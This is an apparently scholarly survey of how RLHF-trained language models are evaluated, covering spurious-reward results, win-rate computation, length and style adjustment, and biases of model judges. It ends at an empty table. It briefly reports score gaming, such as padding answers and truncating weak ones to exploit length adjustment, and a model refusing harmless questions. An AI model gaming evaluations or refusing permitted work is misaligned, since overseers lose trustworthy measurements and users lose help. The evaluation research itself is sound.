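In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so only 7.7 points of the gain depended on the rewards being correct. Rewarding wrong answers also produced a large gain. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards.

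Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, but clipping can restrain the two directions unequally. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can't reach, so clipping only restrains its fall. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so clipping can restrain its rise too. Over many updates, this can favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write its solutions as computer code without running it, and the share of answers in this style rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. In this model, the style is associated with better mathematics scores.

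In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had scored their base models too low. They said reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. The *Spurious Rewards* team later reported, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Much of the improvement was evidently available without training.

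There is also strong evidence of memorisation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random and incorrect rewards improved it little or not at all.

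*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests that format contributes to the gains. On LiveMathBench, a test with no sign of memorised answers, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

Neither clipping nor memorisation seems to explain all of the gains. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

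In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on synthetic problems, and leaked test questions can't fully explain them. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more selective data had begun. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. With answers written by the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The best single run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, but that run used the earlier checkpoint's answers, for which the average gain was only 4.5 points.

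The effect also depended on the prompt. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that random updates can bring out abilities that a model already has but seldom uses.

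All these experiments used mathematics problems and rewards for checkable answers, but they still give a reason to doubt that a benchmark gain after RLHF comes from the human preferences behind the reward. A second run with shuffled rewards would show how much of the gain appears without those preferences.

### Other tests with a checkable answer

Multiple choice has advantages over the alternatives. Scoring by letter probabilities takes a single step per question, and anyone with the same model, questions and program can reproduce the result. The score doesn't depend on a judge's taste, so a longer or more confident answer earns nothing extra. A large drop in the score is also a useful warning of damage, as it was for InstructGPT.

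The best-known weakness of multiple choice is guessing. A model that can correctly answer 60% of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest will score about 70%. Answer matching avoids this by removing the options. The model writes a short answer, and a program or another language model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues argue that this method should replace multiple choice. Unlike multiple choice, it needs a grader that can make mistakes, but comparing an answer with a reference is a much narrower task than judging which of two answers is better.

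A program can run a model's code against tests, and it can check some instructions, such as a word limit, just as easily. These methods assess work closer to what users ask for, but the tests can be faulty. Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, needed repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks, in some cases because the tests didn't match the instructions.

Repeated tries provide another kind of information. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had already failed. A language model graded each answer against a reference. A second model reviewed the failures and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right.

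Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four tries drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n

A question with five right answers out of six scores 5/15, or 33%, although its single-try accuracy is 83%. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so a model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 answers has a single-try accuracy of 96% but a family score of 33%.

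The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. With a single-try accuracy of 97.8%, it would have scored about 70% on families if its errors had fallen at random, so its failures must cluster on a few questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on single tries and 29.4 points behind on family score.

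Kelly and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't isolate the effect of RLHF. But scoring a model their way before and after RLHF could separate new ability from greater consistency, which a single-try score combines. Greater consistency was the main gain in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments.

Refusals also lower the consistency score, and post-training can make them more common. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of tries, all on harmless questions, but this lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

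## How does one model's grading of another become a win rate?

Developers usually measure a win rate by having a second language model do the grading, because people would be too slow and expensive to judge every checkpoint. The win rate depends on the prompts, the baseline and the grader as well as on the trained model.

### From pairs of answers to a percentage

An evaluator first chooses the prompts. The two best-known tests of this kind are AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval has 805 fairly simple English instructions that resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. Arena-Hard began with 500 harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected these from 200,000 prompts that visitors had sent to Chatbot Arena. They grouped the prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo check each one for seven qualities, such as specificity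 and the need for expert knowledge, and sampled from the prompts and topics that scored well.

The policy answers each prompt, and the evaluator pairs its answer with a baseline model's. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, and the original Arena-Hard used an earlier version of GPT-4. The grader reads the prompt and both answers. Graders often favour an answer because of its position, so Arena-Hard shows every pair in both orders, which takes 1,000 judgments per model. AlpacaEval randomises the order instead.

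With both orders, the evaluator averages the results like this:

win rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ ½(aᵢ + bᵢ)

N is the number of prompts, aᵢ is the policy's result on prompt i when its answer comes first, and bᵢ is its result when its answer comes second. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Suppose the policy wins in both orders on one prompt, loses in both on another, and wins on a third only when its answer comes first. The contradictory verdicts on the third prompt average to 0.5, the same as a tie, so the policy's win rate is (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or 50%.

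Benchmarks score the judge's preference in different ways. AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability that one answer is better, so a near toss-up might count as 0.55 instead of a full win. Arena-Hard's judge picks one of five verdicts, and large losses weigh more than narrow ones. Some evaluators also let the judge declare a tie, but *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that allowing ties made verdicts depend more on the order of the answers.

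### Reward models and prompted judges as graders

If the grader is a scalar reward model, the evaluator can count the higher-scoring response as the winner, or use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the score difference into a win probability. The two methods can give different win rates. If a policy scores 0.2 higher than the baseline on 60 prompts and 3 lower on the other 40, its win rate is 60% by the first method and 0.6 × σ(0.2) + 0.4 × σ(−3), or about 35%, by the second.

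A prompted judge reads both answers together, so it can notice that two solutions differ in one step. However, its verdict may change with the order of the answers, which can't happen when a reward model scores them separately. The judge often writes out some reasoning before giving its verdict, and Arena-Hard tells its judge to work out its own answer first.

Either a prompted judge or a scalar reward model can be the more accurate grader, depending on which models are compared. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested both kinds on seven sets of labelled pairs. On average, GPT-5 as a prompted judge picked the answer labelled as better 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best scalar reward model and 65.3% for GPT-4o as a prompted judge.

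### Why win rate has a special status

Zhang and Ranganath proved that a form of win rate is the only measure that meets two conditions. First, when there is one prompt, one possible answer from the policy and one from the baseline, the score must rise with the probability that a rater prefers the policy's answer. Second, the score must weight prompts, policy answers and baseline answers by how often they occur. For example, if a policy behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score must be 70% of the first model's score plus 30% of the second's.

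The result follows because any evaluation is a mixture of simple cases. The second condition makes the overall score a weighted average of the scores in those cases, and the first makes each of them an increasing function h of the preference probability:

score = average of h(P(y preferred to y₀ | x)), over prompts x, policy answers y and baseline answers y₀

With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h stretch some differences in probability and compress others, and because h is applied to each comparison before averaging, it can change which policy scores higher. Suppose raters prefer one policy's answers 60% of the time on every prompt, and another's 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. The first policy has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 57.5%, but if h is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the second scores higher, 0.78 against 0.41.

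If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the log-odds that one answer is preferred to another equal the difference in their true rewards, so the log-odds version of win rate ranks policies in the same order as average true reward. The theorem excludes the DPO loss and likelihood ranking accuracy because neither weights answers by how often the policy gives them.

The theorem covers only measures built from preferences, so it is not an argument against using benchmark accuracy. If raters like confident mistakes, those mistakes will raise even a perfectly measured win rate. The evaluator must also choose whose preferences to use, which prompts and which baseline, and these choices can matter a great deal. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 as the judge in *Rubrics on Trial*, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 51.9% on Arena-Hard.

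### Adjusting for length and style

Models could easily raise their early AlpacaEval scores by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer either in as much detail as possible or concisely, and compared each set of answers with its ordinary ones. The detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%, and the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%.

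To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the policy's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt:

P(judge prefers the policy's answer) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ)

θ is the policy's general strength relative to the baseline. Δ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and γₓ is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline. φ and ψ measure how strongly length and difficulty affect this policy's results. The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less once an answer is already much longer.

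The adjusted win rate is the regression's average prediction with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the policy's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. If the length term for a prompt is 0.6 and the other terms add up to 0.1, the regression predicts a 67% chance of winning with the length term and 52% without it. In the GPT-4 Turbo test, the adjustment narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across models, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

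The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts weak answers down to a few characters, the regression can attribute their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted score was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the adjusted score to 12.2%.

Arena-Hard's style control works in a similar way. It fits a regression that predicts the winner of each comparison from which two models competed and how their answers differed in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is relative, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The model coefficients then estimate how the models would compare if they all wrote in the same style. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to explain everything in detail, its raw score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but its adjusted score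 fell from 41.7 to 39.8.

Adjusting for length can discount useful content, because longer answers are sometimes better for what they add. If RLHF teaches a model to include a missing step in a proof, its answers get longer, and the regression may attribute part of the improvement to length. It has only the token counts, so it can't separate the new step from padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplifying assumption. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts have no well-defined right length. In its experiments, changing the length instructions moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%, which shows that the adjustment doesn't fully remove the effect of length.

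Style affects human votes too. When LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMSYS regards style as a real part of what people prefer and offers the adjustment so that readers can see the effects of style and content separately.

Raw and adjusted scores can lead to different conclusions about the same RLHF run. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each prompt. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for three ways of writing the rubrics:

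| Policy | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Simple prompt for writing rubrics | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| RocketEval, an existing method | 42.1% | 31.9% |
| Their own method, which refines rubrics over several rounds | 47.1% | 38.5% |

RocketEval has a clearly higher raw win rate than the simple prompt, but the two are equal after adjustment for answer length. About half of the last method's gain remains after the same adjustment. A team that saw only the raw win rates would probably overestimate RocketEval's benefit, unless the team's users wanted longer answers.

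### The same answers under different judges

In their 2026 paper on reward modelling, Wang and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO. The first copy's reward model had learned from people's written critiques as well as their choices, and the second's only from the choices. Four judges then compared the two copies' answers on Arena-Hard v2, which has 750 prompts. The last column counts each tie as half a win:

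| Judge | First copy wins | Second copy wins | Ties | First copy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 7.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 7.4% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 6.6% | 52.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% | 52.8% |

All four judges favoured the first copy, so the direction of the result looks fairly secure. The size of its lead looks less secure, because the lead in wins was 23 points with Gemini and less than 6 with Qwen or Kimi. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Kimi gave the first copy the fewest outright wins, but when ties count as half-wins, the copy's win rate is slightly higher with Kimi than with Qwen.

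Judges often agree more about the order of models than about the margins between them. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large won 28.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as judge and 45.5% with itself as judge. The gap partly reflects models' preference for their own answers. Yet three judges put the five models tested in the same order. When Li and colleagues ranked 20 models, many of them closer in quality, the order also depended on the judge. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B.

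### Why the baseline matters

A win rate against a fixed baseline is often used to rank other models indirectly. This assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Averages over prompts can break this rule even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a judge ranks three models' answers to three prompts as follows:

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
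|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B on two prompts out of three, B beats model C on two, and C beats A on two. With C as the baseline, A's win rate is 33% and B's is 67%, so B looks better, even though A beats B on most prompts in a direct comparison.

On a single prompt, a real judge can also prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues tested groups of three models and found that GPT-4 Turbo produced such cycles on 4% to 8% of AlpacaEval prompts, most often when the models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on more than 20%. When they averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models, but milder inconsistencies remained. As a contestant, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo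 should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Such gaps were enough to reorder closely matched models. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank.

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, Zhang and Ranganath show that the best possible policy is the same for every baseline. But the ranking of imperfect policies can still depend on the baseline. Suppose one policy always gives answers of strength 2, and another gives answers of strength 4 half the time and 0 the other half. Against a baseline of strength 1, the steady policy wins 73% of the time and the erratic one 61%. Against a baseline of strength 4, the erratic policy is ahead, 26% to 12%, because half its answers are as strong as the baseline's.

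Very strong and very weak baselines also waste comparisons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on Arena-Hard v2, using each in turn as the baseline, and checked each resulting ranking against one based on all possible pairings. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge and the mid-level Gemma 3 27B as baseline, only about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. With o3, the strongest model, as the baseline, about 21 were. o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about which of the losing models was better. Across the paper's tests, the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

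A round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, avoids relying on one baseline. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the length-adjusted rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, but the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparisons when there are at most three models or when a natural baseline exists. For an RLHF run, the natural baseline is the model before training. Once later checkpoints all beat that baseline on nearly every prompt, comparing them directly with each other is a better way to choose among them.

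## Where do model judges go wrong?

Model judges can favour an answer because of its position, length, formatting or the model that wrote it, and they tend to miss errors they would make themselves. Researchers described most of these faults in 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 was the usual judge. On standard tests, the strongest judges of 2026 rarely change their verdict when the order of two answers is swapped. Judges still strongly favour certain styles and their own answers, and recent findings on length bias are mixed.

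### How well judges agree with people

Researchers usually test a judge on labeled pairs of answers. In MT-Bench (2023), the labels are human preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench's voters more than 80% of the time, which helped make model judges popular. JudgeBench labels pairs by which answer is objectively correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

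Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from the original RewardBench. Their 118 runs produced about 541,000 judgments. To keep the judges comparable, they switched off or sharply limited the reasoning that some models write before answering, so those models might judge better in normal use.

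Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because two raters who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both raters use each of three labels equally often, p_e is 1/3, so agreement on two-thirds of items gives a kappa of 0.5.

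On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues found gaps of 34 to 41 points between the two measures for every judge and attributed them to chance agreement. But the two figures don't seem to cover the same items. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. At the paper's chance level of about 1/3, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77, while a kappa of 0.511 implies agreement on only about 67% of items.

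That lower figure would be expected if kappa includes the ties. In Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, people called 24% ties. A judge that almost never declares a tie, and agrees with people on 85% of the pairs that people didn't call ties, would agree with them on about 65% of the whole sample. Soumik did count ties, and five judges with various prompts agreed with people on 58% to 71% of pairs, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.55. Correcting for chance therefore explains only about 8 points of Gemini's 34-point gap, and the ties explain most of the rest.

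The choice of benchmark also changes which judge looks best. The table shows six of the 21 judges, with their ranks by kappa in brackets:

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by order, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.977 | 0.038 | 4% | 2% |
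| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.958 | 0.004 | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.954 | 0.057 | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12% | 22% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.992 | 0.192 | 19% | 37% |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 12 places higher. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks. This is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so tiny differences change their order, whereas on JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also test different skills, since a judge can predict what people like without being able to tell which proof is right. A team that wants to know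 whether RLHF made answers more accurate should give more weight to JudgeBench.

### Position

Norman and colleagues report that in earlier studies, swapping the order of two answers changed 25% to 50% of model judges' verdicts. In their own tests, swapping changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still favour an answer because of its position. When Qwen 3 8B saw the same pair in the same order several times, its verdicts were nearly identical (repeatability 0.992 out of 1). But its position bias was 0.192, meaning one of the two positions won about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability alone is poor evidence that a judge is sound.

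A low position bias can also hide inconsistent verdicts, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of 0.020 but changed 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the order of the answers changed.

Verdicts are less stable when the answers are closely matched. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all cut to similar lengths. When the judges had to pick a winner, the order of the summaries decided the verdict for 24% to 53% of the pairs. GPT-OSS-120B changed about 24% of its verdicts here, compared with about 5% on MT-Bench. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could reverse the bias. Successive checkpoints of an RLHF run often give similar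 answers too, so a judge may be less stable on them than on MT-Bench.

Some older judges are less consistent than random choice when the order of the answers changes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families and found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random choice would change the winner in about half, so a higher rate means the judge is systematically following position. The Gemma judge's rate was 78.8%.

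### Length

Early studies found that model judges clearly preferred long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong. Findings like this led AlpacaEval's developers to adjust its win rates for length. But Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

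Soumik tested five of the same judges on 50 pairs of short and long answers. A language model wrote the long answers by expanding the short ones from an average of 64 words to 178, under instructions to add detail but no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge, which would call each pair a tie, would score zero. The last column gives the equivalent score for pairs with the same content, one in markdown formatting and the other in plain prose.

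| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict, Norman and colleagues | Preference for the longer answer, Soumik | Preference for markdown, Soumik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Since the judges are the same, the disagreement must come mostly from the tests. Two MT-Bench answers can differ in correctness, completeness and tone as well as length, and any of these can decide the verdict. Soumik's pairs differ in little except length, so even a weak preference about length can decide it. When Soumik cut long answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges nearly always chose the complete version. Three of the judges therefore favor longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, while GPT-4o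 and Claude Sonnet 4 favor them mostly when it adds something.

The effect can also appear with ordinary, unpadded answers. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The correlation was about 0.25, and two of the four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, had scored about 0.01 or less on MT-Bench. Equalising the lengths, by holding each summary to a tenth of the article's length, reduced the longer one's share of wins to 57%. Some of the original wins may have been deserved, because a longer summary has room for another fact.

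The newest judges also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. Some of the extra length was probably useful here too, but a study they cite found that long answers scored highly even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

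Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the puzzle to MT-Bench's labels in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A simple predictor using only the answers' surface features matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, so a judge can agree with the voters partly by relying on the same features. Norman's near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that a judge would ignore padding, one of the most common effects of RLHF.

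Reward models can be biased towards either verbose or concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a DeBERTa reward model picked the correct solution to maths problems 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%.

### Style over substance

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content. Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer chose between the versions in 30 pairs without knowing the judges' choices. They picked markdown 57% of the time. The four judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o, the fifth, picked it 53% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise benchmark, but the gap between them and the four judges is wide. The judges' preference for markdown was generally strongest on technical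 and factual questions, where formatting may help readers, and weakest on creative writing.

Judges' preference for markdown is most harmful when the better-looking answer is worse. LLMBar tests this with pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features. With a simple prompt, the five judges chose the better answer 67% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

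Judges can also miss changes in substance. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. At a matched level of stability, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that changed only the wording, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that human annotators said should change it. They were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim, such as from "this basin" to "all basins", than when it made the claim more certain. If RLHF teaches a policy to drop its hedges, a judge may well miss the change.

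### Preference for a judge's own answers

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing the rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven judges gave them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight.

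GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, ranking its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did (about 1.7 on average, compared with about 4.7). Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also placed them near the top, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above few competing answers but still overrated them by 0.32 places.

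The judges did not know who had written the answers. Revealing the names on 200 of the questions slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding names gives little protection. The bias may come from a shared style or shared ideas about what makes a good answer. The comparison can't establish which judges were right, because physicians had not finished the planned review.

Judges can also favour answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues had each of four model families judge answers from all four. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges averaged 42.1%. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Comparing a judge's support for its own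 family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

Other tests have found no such preference. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges did not favour answers from their own model family once the analysis adjusted for human ratings of the same answers and for the other judges' opinions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues by having ten models judge sets of story constraints instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source, so much of the bias in ordinary text seems to come from style. Labelling a set as the judge's own still raised its score, regardless of who had chosen it.

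A judge can also seem to prefer its own answers because the questions are too hard for it. If it can't solve a problem, it may accept any plausible wrong answer, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends checking whether the judge favours its own wrong answers more than wrong answers from an equally capable model.

### Preference leakage

A judge can inflate a policy's scores when the judge is related to the model that produced the policy's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for this inflation. The two models may be the same or belong to the same family, or one may have been built from the other or its outputs.

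In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. A copy's teacher is the large model whose answers it was trained on. The leakage score takes a copy's win rate when its own teacher judges, subtracts its average win rate across the two copies' teachers, and divides the result by that average. If two copies are equally good but each wins 64% when its own teacher judges and 36% when the other teacher does, the score is (64 − 50) / 50, or 28%.

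Leakage depends on which models are involved. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average leakage score was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the small model and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B. For Llama and Gemini, the averages were 16.4% and 21.9% respectively, but for GPT-4o and Llama, the average was close to zero. Leakage also grew with the share of machine-written answers in the training data.

These results come from supervised fine-tuning, but training on a model's preference labels could cause the same problem in RLHF. Suppose a team trains one policy on GPT-4o's preferences and another on human preferences, then uses GPT-4o to judge between them. The first policy may win because it has learned GPT-4o's preferences, and the team could mistake this for an advantage of its training method. If both policies learn from GPT-4o's labels, the bias in their scores should partly cancel when they are compared with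 each other, but it can still exaggerate their gains over the starting model. A judge unrelated to either dataset would give a fairer comparison.

### Errors the judge would make itself

A model judge without a reference answer has to work out what is correct. For questions with a single right answer, *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes that the judge in effect solves the problem again and checks whether its answer matches the one it is grading. On this theory, a judge can grade such questions only as well as it can solve them.

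*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) partly supports the theory. In one experiment, a large model repaired flawed answers, then chose between two answers by a smaller model, only one of which fixed the flaw. The large model chose correctly on 87.7% of the prompts where it could make the repair unaided, but on only 72.2% of those where it had needed a user's feedback. A very small coding test in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had a similar result. An expensive judge praised a bug that also appeared in its own solutions, while a cheaper judge that reliably solved the task did not praise the bug.

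Finding a mistake can be easier than solving the problem. In *Cliff* (2026), Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B were clearly worse at mathematics than the strongest model tested, but they reliably found the first error in wrong solutions, and their answers agreed well with those of human experts.

When judges do make mistakes, they tend to be too lenient. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60% to 65% of the mistakes were wrong answers that the judge accepted. (This is a share of the judge's mistakes. The false-positive rate is a share of all wrong answers.)

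A reference answer should help most with these errors, because the judge no longer has to find the solution. But many of the open-ended prompts that teams use RLHF for have no reference answer.

### What reduces these errors

Soumik compared several remedies on the same five judges. The table gives the average change in agreement with the labels, in percentage points, with the range across judges in brackets:

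| Remedy | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
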